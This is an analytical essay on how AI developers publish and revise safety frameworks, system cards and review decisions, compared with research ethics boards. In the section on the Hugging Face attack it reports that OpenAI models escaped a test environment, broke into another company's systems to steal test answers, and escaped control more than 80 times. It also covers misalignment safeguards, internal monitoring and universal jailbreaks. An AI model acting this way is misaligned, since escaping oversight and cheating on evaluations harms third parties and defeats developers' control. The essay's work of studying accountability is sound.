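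The models' codes agreed well on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but less well on whether the company had announced the change. On a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the two second coders scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's final codes, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of their disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced.

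The strict rate is more stable than the lenient rate. When Zhu re-examined 249 disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. But the strict rate does depend on how finely one divides the text, and counting by section instead of by commitment lowers it to 49%.

Some individual codes are also debatable. Under Zhu's rules, anything after "e.g." is only an illustration, so the loss of Google DeepMind's "2x" would not be material by itself, although the loss of the 2020–2024 baseline might be. The comparison of weakenings with strengthenings includes only 54 strengthenings, two of them from OpenAI. Nobody has made the same count for safety rules in other industries, such as airlines or chemical plants, so it is hard to know whether 64% is unusually high.

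Despite these doubts, readers can check the main examples because Zhu published the old and new wording side by side. The study is good evidence that company summaries do not reliably describe what has changed, but weaker evidence of how unreliable they are or which company is worst.

### Do public rules become vague rules?

A critic of publication could cite these findings as support. Suppose Larch's private rules give testers two weeks to attack a new filter. Once the rules are public, Larch's lawyers will point out that a promise of two weeks is easy to break and easy to prove broken, and will suggest replacing it with "adequate time", which is a worse rule than the one Larch had in private.

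Google DeepMind and xAI both removed numbers from their thresholds in revisions to their rules, and Zhu found similar losses repeatedly among changes to thresholds and triggers. According to its changelog, Anthropic replaced several specific testing requirements with general ones in 2024. One of the replaced requirements had set aside 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's full abilities.

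The rules could also be vague for reasons other than publication. Anthropic explained its 2024 change by saying that specific methods can become outdated as research advances, which would be just as true of a private rulebook. Outsiders can't compare the companies' public rules with what they would have written in private, so they can't tell how much of the vagueness comes from publication.

Public rules can also become more exact. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its research threshold to address a case raised in discussion, in which AI tools speed up research dramatically but overall progress stays level because everything else slows down. The new text makes clear that this would not count as crossing the threshold. This precision is what allows readers to object that the revision makes the threshold harder to reach.

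Vagueness also hurts the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the original idea of these policies, explains that one aim was to make developers hurry to prepare protections. If a company has declared that it cannot safely train a model without specific protections, its staff have a strong reason to get them ready in time. The phrase "adequate time" for testing gives Larch's staff no such reason.

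There are also good reasons to loosen a rule. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre for AI governance, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If Larch cannot test for two weeks, it should change the rule publicly before the next review.

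A redline marks the changes between two versions of a document. Ordinary software can produce one in minutes, so a company that already publishes both versions can add one with very little effort. Anthropic has issued redlines for five of its eight revisions. Zhu traced one of those revisions in full, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes among the 61 commitments. The redline marked all five, while Anthropic's written summaries left out two or mentioned them only vaguely. In a redline of Larch's framework, "two weeks" would be struck out with "adequate time" beside it, and a journalist could ask why the wording changed.

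Redlines are less useful when a company rewrites the whole document, because almost everything is then marked as new. Anthropic did not publish one for version 3.0 of its policy, its largest revision. It published a redline for version 3.1, but did not explain whether two of the five changes tightened or loosened the policy. Zhu therefore proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it makes the policy stricter or looser, so that readers can check the list against the text. Current law does not require this. California requires a company to justify a material change, but the company can do so without listing what it altered.

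Readers also need the old versions. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with an edited file under the same version number, and the new wording narrowed the range of models it covered. Anthropic's separate framework for its legal duties has a changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so nobody can check the changelog against them. If a developer keeps every dated version online, outsiders can produce their own redlines even when the developer hasn't provided any.

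None of this helps if a rule was vague from the start. Redlines might encourage vague first drafts, since a company that knows any later weakening of a rule will be public may prefer to promise less at first. The best check on that is to compare companies, as Stelling and colleagues did. If a competitor has published a precise version of the same rule, Larch will find it hard to argue that precision is impossible.

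## Publishing decisions so that outsiders can check them

Once a company's rules are public, outsiders can compare them with its decisions. How much they learn depends on what the company publishes about each decision, and the least it can publish is the verdict.

### Why a bare verdict says little

Suppose Larch tests its next model, Larch 4, for dangerous biology skills and announces only that it passed. Assume that one in ten models of this kind is dangerous, and that the test wrongly flags 10% of safe models. The value of the announcement then depends on how many dangerous models the test catches. For 1,000 such models, 100 of them dangerous, the numbers work out like this:

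| | Test catches 90% of dangerous models | Test catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | 810 | 810 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 10 | 50 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 10 ÷ 820 = 1.2% | 50 ÷ 860 = 5.8% |

Larch would make the same announcement with either test, although the weaker one leaves nearly five times the risk. A test that caught only 10% of dangerous models would be worthless, because it would flag safe models just as often and the chance of danger after a pass would still be 10%. The remaining risk also depends on the starting assumption. If three in ten models were dangerous, a pass would leave a 4.5% chance of danger with the better test and 19% with the weaker one.

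Real companies can't measure a test's catch rate this precisely, because they have no set of models already known to be dangerous on which to try the test. But someone who knows how a company tests can estimate the rate roughly. A test will miss more if the model refuses to answer the dangerous questions, or if the company tries each question only once when an attacker could try hundreds of times.

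OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes two scoring rules that make the company's tests more likely to catch a dangerous model. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts a refusal to do a task as a success at that task. In its simulated network attacks, it counts a model as capable of an attack if the model succeeds at least once in 16 tries. A reader who saw only the verdict would not know about either rule.

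Even careful tests can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that was trained to work on long tasks and that a limited number of staff had begun to use. The model failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Someone who knew only the model's original test results would have had no reason to expect these failures.

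Many system cards do not explain enough for readers to judge the tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had six experts grade seven developers. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism, and none of the three scored above a C+ for risk assessment. One reviewer complained that the reasoning linking a test to a risk was "usually absent". The institute advised even Anthropic, which ranked first, to explain how each test relates to a particular danger.

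Those grades date from July 2025. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, published seven months later, does better on cybersecurity. The company describes the limits of each of its three cyber tests and concludes that a model could do well on all three and still be below the threshold. It provides much less information about whether the model could work alone for long periods, which became a main point in a public dispute.

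### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework with the release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and accused the company of breaking its own rule and therefore violating SB 53.

The rule is in a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The table describes the risk at each threshold in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. A model that reaches the High level for cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it at large scale internally. (A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research.) The safeguards column adds no other condition to this requirement.

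The risk column describes a model that gets around OpenAI's technical controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is roughly the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without a human directing it. A second table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response when a model is High in any category. But that entry appears under the heading of long-range autonomy, so it is unclear from the table whether a High model without such autonomy needs the report.

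On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it has treated as High for cybersecurity. The model had reached the warning level on all three cyber tests. In the simulated network attacks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was over the High threshold, but could not rule it out.

In the same system card, OpenAI disclosed that it was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but not in real time. It acknowledged that such monitoring could not prevent harm in the way that an adequate report on safeguards for internal use would require. It also said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for High models that also had long-range autonomy.

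*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the exchange that followed. The Midas Project argued that the High rating had triggered the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this, and that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53.

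The critics did not accept this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. And if the rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release.

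On the wording, the critics have the better case. The table's safeguards column sets out what staff must do, and it contains no exception for models without long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reading has some logic, because there is less reason to guard against a danger that a model cannot pose. But the company announced this reading in the same document as the result it excused. If Larch found a similar gap in its rules, it could publish a correction before holding the review.

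It is harder to say whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this, and the other evidence in the card is mixed. Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. In other tests by Irregular, it often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to.

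The card also shows that OpenAI used two standards of proof, which matters more than either side's reading of the table. OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence that the model had it. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to both questions, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the rule. Readers can see this because the company published its reasons along with its conclusions.

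No public ruling on the complaint has followed. The California Attorney General's Office told Nolan that it could not comment on any investigation or confirm that one existed.

### What happened after the Hugging Face attack

The argument resumed in July, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a stronger unreleased model. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that a model able to work alone for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now.

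Critics also compared the attack with the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. A model can reach this threshold either by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal, or by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought that the models had reached the threshold on a plain reading, but accepted that the phrase about severity was open to dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about this, but promised a technical report after it finished its own review.

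OpenAI then tightened its monitoring. In August, it said it had concentrated on staff's use of its most advanced models and on its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Under the new rules, if the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. By November, the company was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

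There is little sign that the February critics caused these changes. OpenAI attributed them to the attack and to evidence about Astra's abilities, and its August announcement does not mention the complaint. OpenAI had also promised in February to clarify the disputed wording in future versions of the framework, but the old text was still in use in September. It is also unclear whether the safeguards the Midas Project wanted would have stopped the attack, because they applied to large-scale internal use and the models escaped during a test.

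California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records a formal investigation that began in August and a subpoena in September. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, cites laws against unfair competition and nuisance in its caption. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public with assurances about strict control and constant oversight of its tests. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations, but they indicate that a company's published statements can become evidence against it outside SB 53 as well.

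The same complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Watchdogs can compare a rule only with the outcomes they hear about, and they have no power to demand the rest.

### Other broken rules, and one that changed

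xAI provides a simpler example. It published a safety policy in August 2025 and soon afterwards released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. In the week that California's governor signed SB 53, The Information reported that the release had violated the policy, according to xAI's own documents. AI Lab Watch, which tracks the safety practices of AI companies, had spotted the violation. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs it, accused xAI of breaking the policy and "trying to do so quietly".

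Someone exposed the violation by comparing xAI's rule with its account of the model, neither of which would have been enough alone. That person needed no subpoena, leaked document or access to the model. xAI faced no penalty under SB 53 because the law had not yet taken effect. Critics have had less to compare since xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty.

Criticism has changed a developer's conduct at least once, though that case concerned a different kind of rule. OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy after the press revealed the policy's highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers that had done so, and it urged four of the others to match OpenAI's standard.

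In that case, reporters had to uncover the rule before anyone could object to it. They could then quote the offending clauses, and readers could see the problem without understanding AI. The argument about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on a column in a table and a capability that nobody could measure well. That probably made it easier for OpenAI to stick to its decision, though with so few cases it is hard to be sure what makes a company change its decision.

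### Cotra's case for publishing evidence

All these critics were checking a company's conduct against its promises. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that something else is more urgent. Cotra, who worked on the evaluation group METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, is concerned with the risk that humans lose control of AI systems.

Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. As a result, most of what companies claim about this risk is too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra thinks auditors have a useful role, but worries that it is premature to talk mainly about "verifying" safety claims.

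Even if an honest auditor confirmed that Larch followed its framework when it reviewed Larch 4, readers would not know whether the test catches 90% of dangerous models or 50%.

Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and to publish as much of it as they can. An investigator would work like a scientist, forming hypotheses about what might go wrong and looking for ways to test them, rather than going through a company's claims one by one. Readers would have to trust the investigator to report observations honestly, but could judge for themselves what the observations meant.

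Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn from one another, since social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than company employees do, could help set standards. The public could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

Cotra acknowledges that this approach has practical limits, because investigators have limited time and companies will want to redact their intellectual property. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack has an appendix on methods, but METR did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra still believes a careful reader of the report can interpret the events about as well as its investigators.

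Cotra's argument may not extend to every danger that developers test for. The essay is about evidence of whether a model deceives its developers, which is usually safe to publish, but detailed evidence about how well a model helps people make a pathogen may not be.

Checking promises remains useful even if Cotra is right about the science. The Midas Project needed no theory of misalignment to notice that a table required a safeguard and that OpenAI had not shown it was in place. But it could not establish whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy without the kind of evidence Cotra has in mind. Some of that evidence may now be coming. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company to independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

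### The case against more reporting

More reporting takes time, much of it from people who could otherwise be testing models. OpenAI writes an internal report on its safeguards and then a public summary that leaves out details an attacker could use. Larch would have to do the same with a far smaller staff.

Disclosure adds less work than critics sometimes suggest, because they mistakenly count the tests themselves. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one of its safeguards, a system that identifies dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI needed those tests to know whether the safeguard worked. Publishing the results added only the work of writing them up and deciding what to leave out.

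A more serious objection is that SB 53 requires developers to report on a new model when they deploy it, which is when staff are busiest. If a report can delay a launch, managers will press staff to finish it on time, even if its quality suffers. Testing could suffer too. Larch's testers had only three days to attack the filter on Larch 3, and they might have had only two if some of them had also had to write fifty pages by the launch date.

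Reports tied to a launch can also come too late. Staff may use a model for months before the public gets it, and during that time it could sabotage their work, or someone could steal it. The model that OpenAI paused in July failed while only OpenAI staff were using it. Tying reports to launches might also lead people to think a model is harmless until it goes on sale.

One alternative is to have companies report every quarter, or within a month of a launch. They would also have to report on an unreleased model if it was much more capable than anything on the market and staff had been using it for longer than a set period. A company could delay publication by a few months to avoid revealing its plans. Anthropic's Risk Reports and the confidential summaries on internal use that California receives already follow roughly this pattern.

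Quarterly reports may come out weeks after a model goes on sale, too late for critics to influence the launch. In practice, a report on launch day hardly helps them either. The Midas Project's complaint, for example, became public after GPT-5.3-Codex was out. Quarterly reports also require readers to judge the risks of the next model from evidence about an earlier one. This works if models improve gradually and the safeguards have some margin to spare, but if AI research speeds up sharply, three months between reports may be far too long.

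The last objection is that companies that have to publish bad results may stop looking for them. In the worked example, a company that publishes only verdicts would benefit from using the weaker test. If Larch 4 is dangerous, it has a 10% chance of passing the test that catches 90% of dangerous models, but a 50% chance of passing the one that catches half. Customers would see the same "pass" from either test, and the weaker one is probably cheaper.

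This is a reason to publish details of the test along with the verdict, since outsiders could then see that the test was weak. But companies also have a reason to leave out details that critics could use against them. Critics of GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, could cite OpenAI's own admissions that its monitoring was inadequate for a safeguards report and that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. OpenAI would have been harder to accuse if it had written less, and its lawyers might well cut such admissions from the next system card.

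OpenAI still publishes some bad news. The GPT-5.3-Codex card reports that testers found six complete "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably got past a safeguard, and 132 cases in which that safeguard should have blocked something but did not. Britain's AI Security Institute developed another universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged its other protections sufficient. Readers can disagree with that judgement, but they know what the company found before it released the model.

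A company that discloses nothing also risks a poor grade when outsiders rate its safety practices. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek an F for risk assessment, and Meta a D, after finding no substantive testing for large-scale dangers in what they reported. But poor grades may not worry a company much, and outsiders can't tell from them whether it tested without reporting the results or never tested.

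A precise procedure makes it harder for a developer to skip tests that might produce bad results. If Larch commits in its framework to running a forty-person study whenever a model scores above 70% on the automated test, and Larch 4 scores 78%, readers will expect to see the study. Larch can then publish the result, even if it is awkward, or explain why it broke its rule. If Larch writes only that staff "may conduct further testing where appropriate", it can skip the study, report the 78% and truthfully state that it followed its procedure.

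## Publishing the reviewers' deliberations: lessons from research ethics boards

Larch kept its reviewers' four-to-one vote and the fifth member's objection private, as American AI laws allow. America's institutional review boards (IRBs), which review research on human subjects, have worked similarly since the 1970s. They follow written procedures but rarely publish their decisions or reasons, and researchers have spent years trying to find out what outsiders miss as a result.

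### What American boards must write down

US federal rules require a board to have written procedures and keep minutes. According to joint guidance from the health department (HHS) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the minutes must show who attended, what the board decided and how many members voted for, voted against or abstained. They must also give the basis for refusing a study or demanding changes, and summarise any disputed points ("controverted issues") and how the board resolved them. Boards do not have to record how each member voted.

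If Larch's reviewers were an institutional review board, their minutes would have to include the four-to-one vote and the argument about the three days of testing, but would not have to name the dissenter. Regulators have reprimanded boards whose minutes described votes only as "passed unanimously".

When a board refuses a study, it must send written reasons to the researcher and the institution, and give the researcher a chance to respond. It has no equivalent duty to explain why it found the risks of an approved study acceptable, so the people whom a mistaken approval puts at risk may never see the reasoning behind it.

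Boards must keep their minutes for at least three years after the research ends. Federal rules let HHS and FDA officials inspect and copy the minutes but don't give the public that right.

### Lynch's case for openness

Demanding "transparency" from IRBs is as vague as demanding it from AI developers. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a lawyer who teaches medical ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to make the demand more specific in *Opening Closed Doors* (2018) by asking to whom a board should be open, about what, and how. The table below applies those questions to American boards, drawing on her article and on Evans's interview with her in *Calls for IRB Transparency in a Closed-Door System* (2019).

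| To whom | What federal rules give them | What Lynch suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Written reasons if the board refuses a study | Reasons for other decisions too, in fuller letters; a chance to watch meetings |
| Other boards | Nothing | Shared policies and searchable summaries of past decisions |
| Regulators and the board's own institution | Access to the records | Fuller written reasons, since they can read only what the board wrote down |
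| Participants and the public | No right to the decision or the reasons | Open meetings; approved study plans and consent forms, which researchers could release themselves |

Board staff are busy, and they do what the rules require and move on. Lynch does not accuse boards of hiding wrongdoing, but thinks it is hard for them to justify making decisions in secret when they determine which research can go ahead, much as a government regulator would. Openness would also let boards learn from one another and let outsiders study how well they work.

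Lynch also argues that writing down reasons may change the decision. Lynch told Evans that an opinion that seems fine in conversation can be hard to defend on paper, and wondered whether boards would reach the same verdicts if they had to justify them in writing. Lynch's article cites a 1981 study of American appeal courts, which found that many unpublished opinions lacked basics such as a rationale. This finding is only suggestive, because judges may leave an opinion unpublished when the case is routine. A board could also write careful reasons and keep them private, but it would have less to fear from doing it badly.

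### The same study, different verdicts

The best evidence about what closed decisions conceal comes from Britain, where researchers have sent the same application to many ethics committees at once. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) described a test of twelve committees in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*. The committees had agreed to be tested, but their members did not know which application was the test.

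The proposed trial would compare continuing premature babies' milk feeds during a blood transfusion with stopping them, both of which are common practice. It would enrol babies unless their parents opted out. Nine committees approved the trial, all after asking for changes or more information. Three refused because they considered opt-out consent invalid, and one of these called it "recruitment without consent". Some of the other committees had raised no concerns about opt-out consent.

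In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) examined two similar exercises run by the Health Research Authority, which oversees the committees in England. One application was for a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. The other was for a study of a box in which babies could sleep more safely beside their parents.

| Study | Committees | Approved or asked for changes | Refused | Pairs of committees that disagreed |
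|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding premature babies | 12 | 9 | 3 | 27 of 66 (41%) |
| Herbal medicine | 15 | 9 | 6 | 54 of 105 (51%) |
| Sleeping box | 20 | 15 | 5 | 75 of 190 (39%) |

The last column counts every possible pair of committees. Two committees picked at random were about as likely to disagree as to agree on whether to refuse the herbal medicine trial.

The herbal medicine and sleeping box figures may exaggerate the problem. Those committees knew they were taking part in an exercise and couldn't question the researchers, who might have persuaded some of them. In the feeding trial, where committees could ask questions, most of those with doubts eventually approved.

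The committees also disagreed about what was worth discussing. For each committee, Trace and Kolstoe calculated the share of its points that more than half of the committees raised. One committee raised nine points about the herbal medicine trial, four of which more than half of the committees raised, so it scored 0.44. The average score was 0.23 for the herbal medicine trial, 0.35 for the sleeping box and 0.32 for the feeding trial. Only one committee in the three exercises scored above 0.5.

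None of this was visible from the committees' procedures, which the Health Research Authority publishes in detail. The rules left each committee to judge whether opt-out consent was acceptable in a particular trial. Because the committees all worked under the same rules and used the same template for their minutes, a reader would still have expected fairly similar verdicts. A British study at several sites also normally goes to only one committee, so nobody learns what another would have decided.

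Minutes filled only part of this gap. Trace and Kolstoe could see which points each committee had raised, but not why similar discussions had ended in different verdicts. The minutes did not show how a discussion developed or which members took part. If Larch published equally thin minutes, readers would learn that the reviewers had discussed the filter, but not why four of them thought three days of testing was enough.

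To find out how much its verdict depended on who was on the panel, Larch could give the same two reports to a second panel of five and publish both results. If the second panel voted four to one for a delay, the framework would need a clearer rule about testing.

Evidence from the United States is similar. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed one healthcare improvement study through 14 boards. Twelve approved it through a quicker procedure and two took it to a full meeting. Eleven required documented consent and the other three did not.

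Another American team, Lidz and colleagues, documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the panels did not compare the study's risks with its benefits in half of the reviews, although the rules require risks to be reasonable in relation to benefits. Some members may have made the comparison before the meeting and found nothing to argue about. Even so, anyone who had read only the rules would have assumed the panels discussed it.

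### What three ethics files contained

Publishing a committee's correspondence would let outsiders check its reasoning about a particular study. Mendel, Goldacre and colleagues (2016), in *Problems with ethical approval and how to fix them*, tried to do this for three trials of rheumatoid arthritis treatments, two testing a drug called ocrelizumab and one testing homeopathy.

The patients in the drug trials had already responded poorly to methotrexate, a standard treatment. The control groups still received methotrexate and a placebo, for up to 48 weeks in one trial, although other effective drugs existed. In the application for the other trial, the applicants called the placebo "the main ethical concern". A committee asked whether these patients would be deprived of other treatments, and seems to have accepted an assurance that there were "many options for escape therapy". Mendel and colleagues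 found no sign that it pursued the question further. The consent forms for the two trials did not spell out the extra risks of the placebo group, which included permanent joint damage.

In the 48-week trial, only 26% of placebo patients received the extra drugs that were supposed to protect them, which makes the assurance look weak. The committee could not have known that figure in advance, but someone reading the correspondence could have asked how many patients would actually get the drugs.

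Mendel and colleagues struggled to obtain the files. The drug company, Roche, first refused, saying that an industry code prohibits promoting drugs to patients. It sent some documents after a doctor on the team asked, but withheld the full correspondence, so the team made a freedom of information request to the Health Research Authority. The hospital trust behind the homeopathy trial replied promptly but left out many of the documents, and the team got the rest only after a long exchange.

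The team concluded that it was "naive" to treat a committee's approval as proof that it had dealt with the ethical concerns, and called for committees' correspondence and blank consent forms to be made public routinely. Three trials cannot show how common such problems are, especially as the team picked the homeopathy trial because someone had criticised it on social media. But a larger study would be very difficult while the files are so hard to get.

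### Places with more open records

Some committees already publish more. New Zealand's health and disability ethics committees post their minutes online. In Maryland, Lynch notes, a board must provide its final minutes within 30 days to anyone who asks, although it can redact confidential or privileged passages. The World Health Organization recommended in 2011 that committees make their decisions public, apart from confidential information, according to a blog post by Global Health Bioethics, a network for people working on research ethics.

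In Britain, openness about one trial has led to further research. Gale and colleagues published the twelve committees' minutes and correspondence with their paper, which allowed Trace and Kolstoe to reanalyse them for a different purpose. It is less clear whether publication improves the committees. Outsiders used the minutes to measure inconsistency between the committees, but this did not bring them into agreement.

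### Turning decisions into precedents

Boards could make their decisions more consistent by looking up their earlier ones, as judges do. But *Managing What You Can’t Measure*, an article about software for IRBs, says that many boards have little access to their own past decisions and no way to learn from other boards' reasoning.

*Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent* (Seykora, Coleman and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot project to fix this. The team, which included Lynch, took past decisions about studies comparing existing treatments and tried several ways of summarising them. They wanted a method that was comprehensive, valid, searchable and efficient, but Lynch told Relias Media that none met all four criteria (*IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions*). The team decided that boards would have to write the summaries while reviewing a study, and planned to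 test that next.

AI developers have the same reason to record the basis for their decisions early. If Larch decided in 2028 to publish the reasoning behind its 2026 reviews, its staff would have to reconstruct it from brief minutes and memory. A page written on the day of the vote would be quicker to produce and more reliable, even if Larch waited two years to publish it.

A few institutions have built systems of this kind. *Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making* describes Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre's "decision bank" of its ethics board's past decisions. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* reports that the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which advises on the use of medical records in England and Wales, also adopted a system of precedents.

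Precedents can also spread mistakes. Lynch points to Condorcet's jury theorem, under which agreement among many decision-makers is good evidence only if each is more likely to be right than wrong and they decide independently. Suppose three boards each have a 60% chance of being right. If they decide independently, the majority is right 65% of the time, but if two of them copy the first, all three agree and are right only 60% of the time. If each board has only a 40% chance of being right, an independent majority is right just 35% of the time. Published decisions are therefore more useful if boards give reasons that others can reject.

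### Objections to open deliberations

Ethics files can contain trade secrets and personal information. Murphy, in *Ethics Outside the Box*, an essay in favour of publishing IRB decisions, argues that boards can redact these passages or wait to publish until the study is over. Murphy also considers publishing only the approvals, but accepts that this would make the system less transparent. If AI developers published only approvals, they would hide the reviews that stopped a release, which are among the most useful for judging how strict a company is.

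Another worry is that people talk less freely when others are listening. The Global Health Bioethics post, written by someone who had sat on two ethics committees, explains that members may find it harder to try out ideas, drop them or disagree in front of an audience, particularly one that includes senior colleagues. This is a good argument against open meetings but a weaker one against publishing reasons afterwards, because a board can summarise a dispute without naming anyone. Anonymity would be harder to preserve at Larch, where colleagues could probably guess which of five people had voted against the chief executive's preferred option.

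Written reasons can also end up in court. Lynch admitted to Evans that, from a lawyer's point of view, it may be "better" to write down less. Lynch's article adds that lawsuits over research are fairly rare and that some courts have kept IRB records out of them. AI developers have more reason to worry, since California, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, already accuses the company of breaking its internal policies.

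Murphy and Lynch disagree somewhat about how much work publication would take. Murphy argues that boards already keep minutes and letters, so they would only have to add a written decision, and an outside body could handle publication. Lynch expects openness to take real effort, though she thinks the benefits would outweigh it. The precedent pilot supports Lynch on the effort, because turning existing records into usable summaries proved harder than the team had expected. An AI developer conducts far fewer reviews than a busy IRB, so writing up each one properly should be more manageable.

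Finally, applicants could copy wording that has already won approval, which would often be helpful. Andrew Hedrick, who works for the IRBs at Ohio State University, told Relias Media that standard consent forms leave less guesswork for the board. A clear explanation of a risk is no worse for being copied. Copied assurances are more worrying, because a company that knew a committee had accepted "many options for escape therapy" could reuse the phrase even if its patients were unlikely to get the drugs. Reviewers can respond by asking for evidence specific to the study, much as testers have to when developers tailor a model to a known test.

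### Where the comparison with AI fails

An IRB protects particular people, who can usually read a consent form and refuse to take part. Larch 3 might endanger anyone a novice could infect with a biological weapon, and nobody asks those people for consent. They have a stronger claim to know Larch's reasons than the general public has to know why an IRB approved an arthritis trial.

IRBs also answer to a regulator, but officials audit only a small percentage of the country's 2,300 boards each year and mostly check whether a board followed procedure, according to Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, published in July 2026. A board could therefore pass an audit while approving studies that put patients at unreasonable risk. HHS acknowledges in *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* that no validated measures exist for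 the protection of human subjects. But an IRB must still record its votes and disputes, and officials can demand to see those records. American AI laws do not require even that of AI developers, which weakens the case for letting them keep their deliberations private.

An IRB also has more power than Larch's reviewers, whom the company's chief executive can ignore. A study that needs the full board's approval cannot go ahead unless a majority of the members present approve it, and those present must include at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific. Larch's five reviewers all work for the company.

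Commercial IRBs, which research sponsors pay to review their studies, are a closer match. IRB Advisor's *More Research Needed Into How IRBs Operate and Make Decisions* reports that the psychiatrist Robert Klitzman and colleagues asked boards that review studies for multiple sites to let them observe meetings and interview members. About 82% of academic boards agreed, but only 23% of commercial ones did, and none of the largest for-profit boards took part. Some boards that refused cited confidentiality or a lack of time. If AI developers behave similarly, the companies under the most commercial pressure will be the least likely to open their reviews voluntarily.

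Some hazard reviews are also more dangerous to publish than ethics files. An attacker could not use a committee's doubts about milk feeds, but the minutes of Larch's meeting might explain how testers got past its biology filter. American biosafety committees, whose minutes the public can request, are a better guide to that problem than ethics boards.

### Facebook's research review

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to test whether emotions spread between people, showing some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. The effects were tiny, but when the study appeared in 2014, many people were angry that Facebook had not asked the users for their consent. As a private company, Facebook had no legal duty to submit the experiment to an institutional review board. Two of the researchers had ties to Cornell University, whose board decided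 that it did not need to review the work because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

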